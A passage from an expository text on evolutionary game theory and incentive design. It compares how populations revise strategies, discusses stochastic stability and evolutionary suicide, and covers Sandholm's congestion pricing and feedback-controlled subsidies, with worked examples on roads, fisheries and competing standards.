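which is the inflow from other strategies minus the outflow to them. With two strategies, a designer can read the attractors and basins off a graph of this equation. With more, the usual method is to run the equations from many starting points and record where each run ends. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, illustrate the result for learning programs in a game with one good and one bad equilibrium. Of the four starting points they mark, only the one close to the good equilibrium leads there.

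Comparing payoffs is not enough to identify the catastrophic attractors, because payoffs measure only how the players fare. Every firm in an industry may prosper while the industry poisons a river. Shares don't show whether a population is dying out either, because they always add up to one. A designer who is worried about losing something, such as a fish stock or the population itself, has to add it to the model as a variable.

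### Four revision rules

Imitation, the rule behind the replicator equation, is a good model for people who copy successful neighbours and for industries in which profitable firms expand while others close. But imitators never try a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of all cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma keeps cooperating, even though any member would gain by defecting. A designer should therefore test each resting state by adding a few users of every missing strategy.

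Under best response, agents who revise switch to whichever option currently earns the most. In the two-standards game, where *x* is A's share, this gives d*x*/d*t* = 1 − *x* above the threshold of one third and −*x* below it. The rule suits firms or programs that can work out the payoff of every option, including options nobody uses. It is less plausible for a crowd, because it implies everyone changes their mind at exactly the same point.

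Logit choice softens this. A revising agent picks strategy *i* with probability

exp(*F*ᵢ/*η*) / Σⱼ exp(*F*ⱼ/*η*),

where *F*ᵢ is the strategy's payoff and *η* is the noise level. When *η* is close to zero the agent nearly always picks the best option, and when it is large the choice is almost random. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which makes the rule a reasonable first guess for people who compare their options but misjudge them.

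Q-learning is a method by which a program learns from its own rewards, without observing other agents or knowing what game it is in. The program keeps an estimate of what each action pays. After trying an action, it moves the estimate a fraction *α* of the way towards the reward it has just received. (In its full form, the method also counts the rewards the program expects later.) The program often chooses its next action by applying the logit formula to its estimates. If all the programs start alike, learn in small steps and correct their estimates for both actions at the same average rate, the share of action 1 follows

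d*x*/d*t* = *αx*(1 − *x*)[(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*η* − ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))].

The first term in the square brackets gives the replicator equation, apart from its speed. The second pushes the population towards using both actions equally, because the programs keep experimenting. The two terms balance at exactly the shares where logit choice stops changing the population, so in a game with two strategies both rules have the same attractors and basins, although the population moves at different speeds under each.

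For the two-standards game with *η* = 0.25, the rules give these predictions:

| Revision rule | What an agent needs to know | A spreads from a share above | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | its own payoff and another agent's | 33.3% | 0 or 100% |
| Best response | the payoff of every option | 33.3% | 0 or 100% |
| Logit choice | the payoff of every option, roughly | 23.5% | 2.4% or nearly 100% |
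| Q-learning | its own past rewards | 23.5% | 2.4% or nearly 100% |

A designer who is paying people to adopt A and assumes logit choice might stop paying at 28 per cent. If the agents are imitators, A will then die out. The opposite mistake only makes the subsidy last longer than necessary.

### Mistakes in finite populations

These equations describe expected movement. Sandholm cites a theorem that in a large enough population, actual behaviour will very probably stay close to this expected path over any fixed period. Over longer periods, a run of mistakes can move a population from one basin to another.

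Suppose that ten agents play the two-standards game. In each period, each agent picks the better standard given the current shares, but has a 1 per cent chance of picking the other by mistake. Leaving all-B requires at least four mistakes in the same period, which has a probability of about 2 in a million, while leaving all-A requires at least seven, which has a probability of about 1 in a trillion. Over a very long time, the population will therefore spend nearly all its time at A. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if a population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

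Random errors make a population more likely to end up in the state that is harder to leave, which may be the worse one. In the earlier stag hunt, stag hunting collapses if slightly more than a quarter of the hunters err, but hare hunting collapses only if three quarters do. Hare hunting is therefore the stochastically stable outcome.

The usual objection is that this takes too long to matter. With a hundred agents, leaving all-B takes 34 simultaneous mistakes, which has a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ per period, so in practice the starting point decides the outcome. But the economist Glenn Ellison showed that the wait can be much shorter if agents deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the users of the two standards form a ring, each connected to the two beside them, and one user of B switches to A by mistake. If a neighbour revises before this user switches back, the neighbour can earn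 2 by using A or 1 by staying with B, and so switches too. Neither of the pair now gains by switching back, and A spreads around the ring however many users it contains. A model that leaves out who deals with whom can therefore be badly wrong about how long a bad state will last.

### Populations that never settle

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a population can keep moving without any mistakes. Let a win earn *w*, a defeat cost *l* and a tie earn nothing. The product of the three shares, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, is largest at the equal mixture and falls to zero as any strategy disappears. Under the replicator equation it changes according to

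d ln(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)/d*t* = ½(*w* − *l*)[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₂ − *x*₃)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₁)²].

The expression in square brackets is positive everywhere except at the equal mixture. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a defeat subtracts, the product keeps rising and the population spirals inwards to the mixture. If the two amounts are equal, the product stays constant, which is why the population circles in the standard game. If a defeat subtracts more, the population spirals outwards, until nearly everybody plays rock, then nearly everybody plays paper, then scissors. In the circling case, each strategy's share still averages one third over time, so a designer who looks only at long-run averages would miss the swings.

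The revision rule also affects whether the population settles. When a win gains as much as a defeat loses, best response and logit choice bring the population to rest at the equal mixture, whereas imitation would keep it circling. Learning programs may circle too. Follow-the-regularized-leader learners choose actions according to their total past payoffs, and one widely used version obeys the replicator equation. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes that designers commonly use payments to damp these learners' oscillations.

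In a more troubling example from Sandholm, agents consider a strategy at random and switch to it at a rate proportional to what they would gain. They play rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, plus a fourth strategy, a copy of scissors that always earns 0.1 less than scissors. Imitators would eventually abandon the inferior copy. Under this rule, however, a sizeable share of the population keeps using it, because the population keeps cycling and the copy is regularly better than what many agents are doing. A designer who makes a harmful option slightly worse than a harmless one therefore cannot assume that the harmful option will disappear.

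### When behaviour changes the environment

Payoffs may also depend on conditions that the agents themselves alter, as when fishing boats deplete the stock they live on. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add a variable *n* for the environment, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). In their main example, agents in a rich environment play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. In a depleted environment the two strategies exchange payoffs, so cooperation pays better whatever others do. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. Cooperators restore the environment at twice the rate at which defectors degrade it. With *x* as the share of cooperators,

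*ε* d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*)

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)(3*x* − 1),

where a small *ε* means that behaviour changes faster than the environment.

Cooperation spreads while the state of the environment, *n*, is below one half, and the environment improves while the share of cooperators, *x*, is above one third. When the environment is depleted, cooperators take over and it recovers. Defection then has the higher payoff, so defectors take over and the environment declines until cooperation has the higher payoff again. Weitz and colleagues prove that this cycle repeats forever from every mixed starting point except the balance point, *x* = 1/3 and *n* = 1/2. A single inspection could therefore find a rich environment and nearly universal cooperation shortly before both collapse.

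The loops close perfectly only because the payoffs in the two environments mirror each other. More generally, let *g*c and *g*d be what an agent gains by defecting in the rich environment against a cooperator and against a defector. Let *h*c and *h*d be what an agent gains by cooperating in the depleted one, again against each type. When all four are positive, the swings grow if

*g*d/*g*c > *h*d/*h*c,

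and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. If the inequality is reversed, it settles at an intermediate environment and avoids the tragedy.

In one of their examples *g*d/*g*c is 0.25/0.5 and *h*d/*h*c is 0.25/1.5, so the swings grow. Raising *h*d above 0.75 would stop them. A designer could do this by paying cooperators a little over 0.5 whenever they meet a defector in a depleted environment, and reducing the payment in proportion to the environment's recovery. Some incentive of this kind is needed, because if cooperating among defectors has no advantage even in a depleted environment, every mixed population ends up with no cooperators and nothing left to share.

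In this model the relative speed *ε* does not affect which outcome occurs, but *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that speed becomes critical when the environment has its own dynamics, as a regrowing fish stock does. The form of imitation also matters. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) obtains cycles that attract populations from nearby states, which the original model rules out. Weitz and colleagues also assume that the environment can recover from any depletion short of total, whereas a real fishery or forest might not recover from its first deep decline.

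### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists speak of evolutionary suicide when natural selection drives a viable population to extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, analyse a model of consumers and the resource they eat. The resource cannot sustain itself when it is scarce. In one example it settles at a density of 1 if left alone but dies out if it falls below 0.125. A consumer type that harvests with intensity *s* grows at the rate

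*r* = *esN* − *m* − *kC*,

where *N* is the density of the resource, *C* is the density of consumers, *e* is the efficiency with which they turn food into offspring, *m* is their natural death rate and *k* measures deaths from competition among them.

As long as any resource remains, *r* rises with *s*, so a type that harvests more intensively always replaces one that harvests less. Each replacement leaves less of the resource for everyone, and beyond a certain intensity the resource and the consumers die out together. A model that tracked only the shares of the types would show the most intensive harvesters taking over, but not the extinction.

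The warning signs depend on whether consumers compete directly. If they do (*k* above zero), the population can stay at a steady level until that level suddenly becomes unsustainable. If they do not, numbers swing more and more widely until one swing takes the resource below its minimum. The second case surprised biologists, who had assumed that selection could not destroy a population when it consistently maximises a single quantity, as it does here.

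Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, proved for a wide class of models that such a collapse must be sudden, extending an earlier proof. Gyllenberg concluded that a population which dies this way falls from a fairly high density, and that gradual extinction must have some other cause. But Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found an exception. The proof assumes that a rare mutant has a definite growth rate even when the population is extinct. For a sexually transmitted disease, that rate depends on the fraction of hosts who are infected, which is undefined when there are no hosts. In their models, the pathogen can gradually drive its hosts extinct by evolving to be either deadlier or milder. A milder strain lets infected hosts live longer, so a larger fraction of the population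 is infected. If infected hosts have few young, births may no longer make up for deaths.

The mathematics thus proves that adaptation can end in collapse, and this has happened in laboratory populations of bacteria. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather in groups and some turn into spores. Cheating strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, such strains have repeatedly spread in experiments, and some of the populations crashed or died out. Evidence outside the laboratory is scarce, and *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life-history intraguild predation systems* notes that empirical researchers have paid the subject little attention.

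Chance can delay evolution towards extinction in small populations. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, soil microbes produce enzymes that release food for the whole group, and selection always favours microbes that produce less, until the population reaches the point of extinction. In small populations, however, mutants that produce less sometimes fail to spread, and mutants that produce more occasionally take over.

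### Estimating the revision rule from data

A designer seldom knows how agents revise their strategies, and may have little time to watch them. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, estimate the revision rule from a short burst of observations. They make small random changes to the payoffs and record the state, the payoff changes and the rate at which behaviour shifts. They then find the polynomial that best fits these rates while keeping every strategy's share between zero and one. They also require agents to move towards higher payoffs on the whole, meaning that the sum of each strategy's payoff times its share's rate of change is positive whenever behaviour is changing.

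The constraints make up for the lack of data. With only four observations of a simulated two-player stag hunt, the method predicted speeds with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ across 100 starting points, compared with about 0.007 for a small neural network. This test favoured the method because the simulated players followed the replicator equation, which is itself a polynomial. In another game, the players followed a rule that no polynomial matches exactly, and the error was about 0.001 even with 50 observations, compared with 0.006 for the neural network. Canyakmaz and colleagues also assume that the designer already knows the payoffs.

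Their second constraint does not hold for every revision rule. In the two-standards game with *η* = 0.25, logit choosers who start at all-B move to a state where 2.4 per cent use A, although A earns less. A fit that rules out such movement will misdescribe them however much data the designer collects. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this constraint by starting from a list of candidate rules, which must include the true one, and choosing incentives that help to reveal which rule the agents follow.

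Canyakmaz and colleagues check a fitted model by applying new random incentives and comparing the predicted path with the real one. This check is more useful where the candidate models predict different things. With A at 40 per cent, imitation and logit choice both predict that A's share will rise, so seeing it rise does not show which model is right. At 30 per cent, imitation predicts a fall and logit choice predicts a rise, so the direction of change helps a designer choose between them.

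Other discrepancies can show what the model is missing. If a strategy returns after dying out, the agents are not merely copying one another. If the same shares and incentives produce a rise in one year and a fall in the next, something outside the model is probably affecting payoffs, as the environment does in the work of Weitz and colleagues. In a chaotic game, tiny errors grow, so even an excellent model's forecast soon diverges from the real path. Canyakmaz and colleagues therefore measure the state again at each step and make a new forecast.

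Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models of populations that include AI agents typically treat those agents as independent, but agents belonging to one company may act together. If they do, the calculation for a hundred users of the two standards would no longer hold. Thirty-four independent mistakes in the same period are practically impossible, but a single software update could switch 34 copies of one program at once.

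## Charging each choice for its current effect on others

A designer can often measure what a population does without knowing what its members want. A road authority can count cars and time journeys, but it cannot observe how much each driver minds leaving early or prefers a particular route. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, showed that the authority can still bring about the best use of its roads by charging each driver for the delay their choice currently causes others and adjusting the charge as traffic changes.

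An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on the payoffs of others. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging for externalities. In the standard version, the government sets the charge equal to the externality in the efficient state, where total welfare is highest, and it has to know people's preferences to find that state. Sandholm's charge, by contrast, depends only on current behaviour. It also treats drivers as anonymous, so drivers who take the same route pay the same amount.

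### Two routes to work

Suppose drivers choose between two routes. Route 1 takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it, and route 2 always takes 1 hour. Without charges, everyone uses route 1, because it is faster than route 2 until all drivers are on it, and every journey then takes an hour. The mean journey time is *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when half of the drivers use each route.

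Each driver who joins route 1 slows everyone already on it. When the share of drivers on the route, *x*, rises by a small amount, the travel time rises by that amount in hours, so each driver who joins causes the others a total delay of *x* hours. The authority therefore charges the equivalent of *x* hours for route 1 and nothing for route 2. Travel time and the charge together are then equivalent to 2*x* hours on route 1 and 1 hour on route 2. Drivers leave route 1 when more than half of them use it and join it when fewer do, so the population settles with half on each route.

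The drivers gain nothing from the charge until the authority returns the money. Those on route 1 drive for half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half-hour, and those on route 2 drive for an hour, so no one is better or worse off than before. The whole improvement, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to the authority as revenue. In a large population, the authority can share this revenue equally among all drivers without affecting their choices, because one driver's choice barely changes the total.

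Now suppose that roadworks end and route 2 takes only 0.8 hours. The best share for route 1 falls to 0.4, and the charge of *x* produces that share, because 2*x* then equals 0.8. A charge fixed at the old level of 0.5 would send too many drivers to route 2 and leave a share of only 0.3 on route 1. That would lengthen the mean journey only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65 hours. But if route 2 improved to 0.5 hours, the fixed charge would empty route 1. The mean journey would then take 0.5 hours, the same as with no charge, whereas the charge of *x* would reduce it to about 0.44.

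The authority does not need to notice the improvement, because the charge depends only on traffic on route 1. It also makes no difference whether route 2 has become faster or drivers have come to like it more by the equivalent of 0.2 hours, a change in preference that the authority could not have measured.

The charge also sorts drivers by how much they value route 1. Suppose route 2 again takes 1 hour, and the private benefit of taking route 1 is spread evenly across drivers from zero to the equivalent of an hour. With a charge of *x*, the two thirds of drivers who benefit most from route 1 take it. A planner who knew everyone's preferences would choose the same allocation.

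Once traffic settles, the authority has learned the efficient allocation, and Sandholm notes that it can switch to a fixed charge. In his road model, the fixed charge brings drivers back to that allocation after any disturbance to their behaviour. As the example shows, it does not protect against changes in the roads or in drivers' preferences.

### Why total welfare keeps rising

In his 2004 paper, Sandholm extended the result from roads to a general population game. Each agent's payoff has two parts. The common payoff *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the same for everyone who chooses action *i* and depends on how many people choose each action. The private payoff depends only on the agent and the action. The designer knows the common payoffs and nothing about the private ones. The price of action *i* is

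*P*ᵢ(*x*) = −Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ,

which is the harm that one more user of action *i* does to everybody else at the current state. If the action helps others, the price is negative and the designer pays a subsidy.

Let *F̄*(*x*) = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*F*ⱼ(*x*) be the total of the common payoffs. Differentiating it gives

∂*F̄*/∂*x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ.

So after paying the price, an agent earns from each action exactly what one more user of that action adds to total welfare. This holds even with private payoffs, because they add equally to the agent's own payoff and to total welfare.

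A game is a potential game if there is a single function, the potential, whose slopes are the agents' payoffs. Agents who improve their own payoffs then also increase the potential. The two-route game is a potential game even without charges, but its potential is −*x*²/2 − (1 − *x*), which is highest when everyone uses route 1. The charge changes the potential to −*x*² − (1 − *x*), which is minus the mean journey time. In general, the prices create a potential game whose potential is total welfare, whatever the agents' private preferences are.

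The theorem covers any revision rule that meets two main conditions. The first, positive correlation, is the one Canyakmaz and colleagues required of their fitted models. Whenever behaviour is changing, the sum of each strategy's payoff times its rate of change must be positive. Where agents have different preferences, the sum includes all of them, so one group can shift toward lower-paying strategies for a while if the others outweigh it. The second condition, which Sandholm calls noncomplacency, is that the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. He also assumes that the speed of adjustment varies smoothly with the state.

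Under the prices, the sum in the first condition is the rate at which total welfare changes. Welfare therefore rises as long as behaviour is changing, and by the second condition behaviour stops changing only at an equilibrium. That equilibrium could still be at a lower peak of welfare, so Sandholm requires total common payoffs to be concave, meaning that their graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. A concave function cannot have a second, lower peak, and adding private payoffs does not create one. Every equilibrium is then efficient, and the population reaches efficient behaviour from every starting point.

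Imitation violates the second condition, because no one switches once everyone uses the same strategy, but the result still holds if every strategy has some users at the start. Best response changes abruptly when payoffs cross, but Sandholm notes that the proof can accommodate this. Logit choosers reach only an approximation. With a noise level of 0.25 and a route 2 time of 0.8 hours, about 43 per cent of them settle on route 1 instead of 40.

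If people revise at intervals, too many of them may react at once. Suppose every driver responds each morning to the previous day's costs. If 60 per cent used route 1 yesterday, it cost 1.2, more than route 2, so today everyone uses route 2. Tomorrow everyone will use route 1, and the mean journey will take an hour every day, as it did without charges. If only a tenth of the drivers reconsider each day, the share on route 1 eventually varies between about 45 and 55 per cent, and the mean journey never takes more than 0.753 hours. Sandholm proves more generally that, in discrete time, the population gets as close to efficiency as the designer likes, provided each adjustment is small enough.

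### Games that the prices repair

Roads meet the concavity condition if each additional car adds at least as much delay as the one before. The authority can set each street's charge by multiplying the number of drivers on it by the delay that one more would cause each of them. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its centre in 1975, using window stickers that police checked. In 1998 it introduced electronic gantries, which let it charge for particular stretches of road and vary the charge with traffic.

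The prices have a larger effect when people also choose when to travel. Early drivers leave queues that delay later drivers, who cannot delay them in return. A game has a potential only if any two actions affect each other's payoffs equally, so without charges the commuting game with two departure times is not a potential game, and traffic is not guaranteed to settle. With charges, early drivers pay for the delay they cause in both periods, late drivers pay only for the delay in their own period, and traffic settles at the efficient pattern. Computer networks have a similar asymmetry, since a video call uses far more capacity than an email and suffers more from delay. Sandholm's solution is a price per unit of capacity that varies with current use.

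In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent who switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 and raises the others' total payoff by 2. The price of defection is therefore 2 higher than that of cooperation, so cooperators end up 1 ahead of defectors at every state. Total payoff is linear, and therefore concave, so the whole population ends up cooperating as long as the charge lasts.

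Sandholm also allows for harm to people outside the game. In a model of polluting firms, the planner values profits, the benefit to consumers and a clean environment. The right tax on each unit of output equals the environmental damage that one more unit would do at current levels. Here the proof requires damage to grow at least in proportion to pollution. If damage levels off, as when a lake is already dead, one more unit of waste does almost no harm, so the tax is close to zero. Firms that start at that level of pollution may keep polluting, even if the lake would recover once they stopped.

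### Fisheries, public goods and markets

Sandholm's agents choose from a short list of actions. The economist Ratul Lahkar and several co-authors have extended the method to agents who choose an amount, such as how much to fish or produce. In *Evolutionary Implementation in Aggregative Games* (2020), Lahkar and Mukherjee study agents whose payoffs depend on their own amount and on the total. They show that, under the standard revision rules, the prices lead to efficiency in models of public goods, public bads such as pollution, and overused common resources. As before, imitation requires a suitable starting point, and logit choice reaches efficiency only approximately.

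Suppose identical fishers share a fishery where the catch per fisher is 10*a* − *a*², and *a* is their average effort. The catch is divided in proportion to effort, and an effort of *x* costs a fisher *x*². Each unit of effort brings a fisher 10 − *a*, so the fishers keep working harder until *a* reaches 3.33. But an extra unit adds only 10 − 2*a* to the total catch, because it leaves fewer fish for the others. The others lose the difference, *a*, so the designer charges *a* per unit of effort. Effort falls to 2.5, and if the designer returns the revenue equally, each fisher's net gain rises from 11.1 to 12.5.

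Lahkar and Mukherjee also let agents differ in how much the total affects them. This is realistic, but it removes part of the method's advantage, because the designer now needs to know the mix of preferences. If some residents value a park more than others do, the benefit of one more contribution depends on who the residents are. Sandholm avoided the problem by assuming that private preferences concern only an agent's own choice, so the designer may not know who likes the coast road but does know how much a delay harms people. Lahkar and Mukherjee suggest estimating the current externality from data, such as how house prices vary with air quality. This is easier than predicting the efficient state, but still difficult.

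Lahkar and Ramani (2021), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pollution Control in Competitive Markets*, find that to set the tax, a regulator needs to know only each firm's output and the damage that output causes, not demand or the firms' costs. The firms need not all follow the same revision rule, because a mixture of rules that satisfy Sandholm's two conditions also satisfies them. An estimated damage function still leads the market to a single state, which is approximately efficient if the estimate is good. The regulator needs so little information because of a strong assumption that the damage a firm does depends only on its own output and is the same for all firms with that output. The regulator can therefore publish one tax schedule and never revise it. If damage depended on total pollution, as it does in Sandholm's model, the tax rate would have to change as firms adjusted.

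### When welfare has two peaks

The two-standards game has positive externalities, since each new user of a standard makes it more useful to its other users. If *x* is A's share, one more user of A adds 2*x* to the payoffs of others, and one more user of B adds 1 − *x*. Subsidizing users by these amounts doubles their payoffs, to 4*x* for A and 2(1 − *x*) for B. The payoffs are equal when *x* is one third, which is also the threshold without subsidies.

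The prices still move the population in the direction that increases total welfare, but here total welfare is convex, with its lowest point at the threshold and a peak at each end. A population with 30 per cent using A moves to the lower peak, where everyone uses B. The designer then pays every user a subsidy of 1 for supporting an inferior standard.

In other coordination games, the prices do move the threshold. In the earlier example, stag hunting spread only if more than three quarters of the population already hunted stag. Each stag hunter raises the payoffs of other stag hunters, so the prices add a subsidy of 4*x*, where *x* is the share hunting stag. A stag hunter then receives 8*x*, compared with 3 for a hare hunter, so the threshold falls to three eighths. The population can now reach the better state from more starting points, but if everyone starts out hunting hare, they will continue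 to do so.

Positive externalities do not always cause this problem. Bandhu and Lahkar (2021), in *Implementation in Large Population Games with Multiple Equilibria*, trace it to whether agents want to do more when others do more. In their model, which could describe education or technology, an investment benefits the investor only if others invest too. When nobody invests, one person's investment helps nobody else, so the subsidy is zero and nobody starts. But a contribution to a public park benefits everyone even if nobody else contributes, so the subsidy is positive from the start and the method works.

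### Waiting for rare mistakes

In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005, final version 2007), Sandholm dropped the concavity condition and relied on agents' mistakes instead. The population is finite, and in each period one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action using the logit rule. The price of an action is now the difference between what the other agents earn and what they would earn if this agent were absent.

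Whenever one agent switches, the change in that agent's payoff after prices equals the change in total welfare *W*. Welfare is therefore a potential again, and a theorem by the economist Lawrence Blume applies. Over a long enough time, the fraction of periods that the population spends in any particular arrangement of agents and actions is proportional to

exp(*W*/*η*),

where *η* is the noise level. As *η* approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time where welfare is highest. This holds for any common payoffs, any private preferences and any starting point.

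In the stag hunt, hare hunting is the stochastically stable state without the prices. The prices put the threshold at three eighths, which makes stag hunting the harder state to leave, so the long-run outcome is efficient.

The difficulty is that the wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population, as Sandholm acknowledges. Suppose ten agents all use standard B, meet one another equally often and choose with a noise level of 0.25. Under the prices, they need an average of about 630,000 individual revisions to reach all-A, which would take more than 170 years if each agent reconsidered once a day. With twenty agents, each would have to reconsider about 65 million times.

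In this game the prices even make the wait longer. Without them, ten agents would reach all-A after fewer than 500 revisions on average. The first agent to try A gives up a payoff of 1 without the subsidies and 2 with them, and logit choosers make a mistake less often when it loses them more. The theorem describes where the population spends its time in the very long run, so a designer who follows it can still delay the escape from a bad state.

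Mistakes could spread faster if agents interacted mainly with their neighbours, as on the ring described earlier. Blume's theorem also holds for such populations. Sandholm hoped to adapt the prices to these populations but left the proof to future research.

### Asking people what they want

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism handles hidden preferences more directly. A road authority using it would ask all drivers for their preferences, calculate the best assignment of drivers to routes and tell each driver which route to take. The mechanism can choose the highest of several welfare peaks immediately, so it doesn't require concavity or time for people to adjust. It also allows preferences that don't divide into a common and a private part.

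But people have to follow their assignments. In Sandholm's example, ten identical agents choose between two activities, each of which pays 10 minus the number of agents doing it. The best arrangement has five agents in each. If the planner cannot tell the agents apart, it can only recommend such an arrangement. Following the recommendation is worthwhile if the others do too, but an agent assigned to the first activity would rather do the second if everyone else chose the first. To make obedience the best choice whatever others do, the planner has to monitor individuals and fine those who disobey.

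With prices, the authority does not have to collect reports, do the calculation or give individual orders. Prices also adjust when new commuters arrive or tastes change, whereas the authority would have to run the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism again. Prices are therefore more practical for a large population that interacts repeatedly and has only one welfare peak, although asking people is easier when a few of them face a single decision.

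Both methods charge agents for their effect on others, but the price depends on what an agent does, while the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment depends on how the agent's report changes what the planner does. The two payments are equal at the efficient state in a very large population but can differ in a small one. If everyone uses the same standard, the prices subsidise every user, but the usual form of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism pays nothing to a user whose report didn't change the outcome.

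Bandhu and Lahkar combine people's reports with Pigou's original charge to deal with multiple peaks. The planner knows which kinds of cost people may have but not how many people have each kind. It asks everyone which kind they have, works out the efficient state from the answers, and assigns each person an amount to invest and a subsidy based on the externality in that state. Each person is too small to change the overall result, so reporting honestly is strictly best. The subsidies leave the planner with a deficit. An equal levy on everyone would cover it, but people with high costs could then end up worse off than if they had not taken part.

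Their solution coordinates the population instantly because it assumes that people carry out their assignments. Someone who expected others to disobey might not want to invest. But part of the solution works without that assumption, because a subsidy set for the efficient state remains even when few people have switched. In the two-standards game, it would pay 2 to each user of A and nothing to users of B. Using A would then earn 2*x* + 2 and using B would earn 1 − *x*. A would earn more at every state, so it would spread even from a very small share. To set this subsidy, however, the designer has to know that all-A is the efficient state.

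## Adjusting incentives in response to behaviour

A subsidy of 2 for every user of standard A would move almost any population to A, but it would cost 2 per user for as long as it lasted. A designer can spend less by adjusting the payment as behaviour changes, which engineers call feedback control. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. Sandholm's prices also respond to behaviour, but they always push towards higher welfare, which in the two-standards game can mean pushing towards the worse standard. With other controllers, the designer chooses the target state. How well these work depends on the designer's budget and knowledge of the game and the agents.

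### A subsidy that follows the share of users

Suppose that 10 per cent of the population uses A and that agents revise by imitation. A user of A earns 0.2 and a user of B earns 0.9, so A will die out unless somebody supports it. Let the designer pay each user of A

*s*(*x*) = 1 − 3*x* + *e*,

where *x* is A's share, 1 − 3*x* is its current disadvantage and *e* is a surplus that the designer chooses. Users of A are then ahead by exactly *e* at every share, and the replicator equation becomes

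d*x*/d*t* = *ex*(1 − *x*).

Under this equation the ratio of A users to B users grows at the constant rate *e*. It has to rise from 1/9 to 1/2, which is a factor of 4.5, so A reaches one third of the population after ln 4.5/*e*, or about 1.5/*e*, units of time. At each moment the designer pays *s*(*x*) to a share *x* of the population. The total cost per member of the population is

∫ *x s*(*x*) d*t* = (1/*e*) ∫ (1 − 3*x* + *e*)/(1 − *x*) d*x* ≈ 0.10/*e* + 0.30,

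where the second integral runs from 0.1 to 1/3. A surplus of 0.1 takes 15 units of time and costs 1.30, while a surplus of 1 takes 1.5 units and costs only 0.40. The stronger push is cheaper because the designer has to cancel A's disadvantage for as long as the push lasts. The surplus itself always costs 0.30, since doubling it halves the time for which the designer pays it. (At exactly one third the population is balanced on the threshold, so the designer must pay for a moment longer.)

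This result depends on the revision rule. Imitators switch faster when the difference in payoffs is larger, so a bigger surplus speeds up the change. Agents who play a best response switch the next time they reconsider, however small the surplus, so the designer gains nothing by offering more than the minimum.

| Surplus *e* | Time to one third, imitation | Cost, imitation | Time to one third, best response | Cost, best response |
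|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The costs under the two rules cannot be compared, because the unit of time depends on how often agents reconsider. But as the surplus grows, one cost rises and the other falls.

A fixed subsidy could also work if the designer knew the starting share. At 10 per cent, a payment of 0.8 puts users of A ahead by 0.1, and their lead then grows. If the true share is only 5 per cent, the same payment leaves them 0.05 behind, and A dies out despite the subsidy. The feedback rule works from any nonzero share because the payment rises as A becomes rarer. However, the designer must know the payoffs. If A's true disadvantage exceeds the designer's estimate by more than *e*, A will shrink, which is another reason to choose a large surplus.

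### Raising a bonus until behaviour changes

Zino and colleagues designed a controller that needs much less information. It adds a bonus *g* to one of the four payoffs in a two-strategy game and adjusts the bonus according to

d*g*/d*t* = *φ*(*x*)*g*,

where *φ* is a function of the population state. The bonus grows where *φ* is positive and shrinks where it is negative. The designer does not have to work out beforehand how large a bonus will be enough, because the bonus keeps rising until people respond.

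The designer has to decide whom to reward. An innovation bonus goes to people who use the desired strategy when they meet someone who doesn't, while a conformity bonus goes to people who use it when they meet someone else who does. A city that wants fewer cars on its roads could offer discounts to people who cycle to work (an innovation bonus) or joint tickets to people who take the train together (a conformity bonus).

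Either bonus works in the two-standards game. Suppose the designer knows only that A spreads unaided once half the population uses it, a cautious estimate because the true threshold is a third. The designer can then increase the bonus while A's share is below one half and reduce it while the share is above one half. The population moves to A from any starting point where somebody uses it, and the bonus fades to zero. When A is rare, its users seldom meet each other, and without help their share shrinks at a rate of nearly 1. The conformity bonus must also grow faster than this, or its average value will fall even as its size increases.

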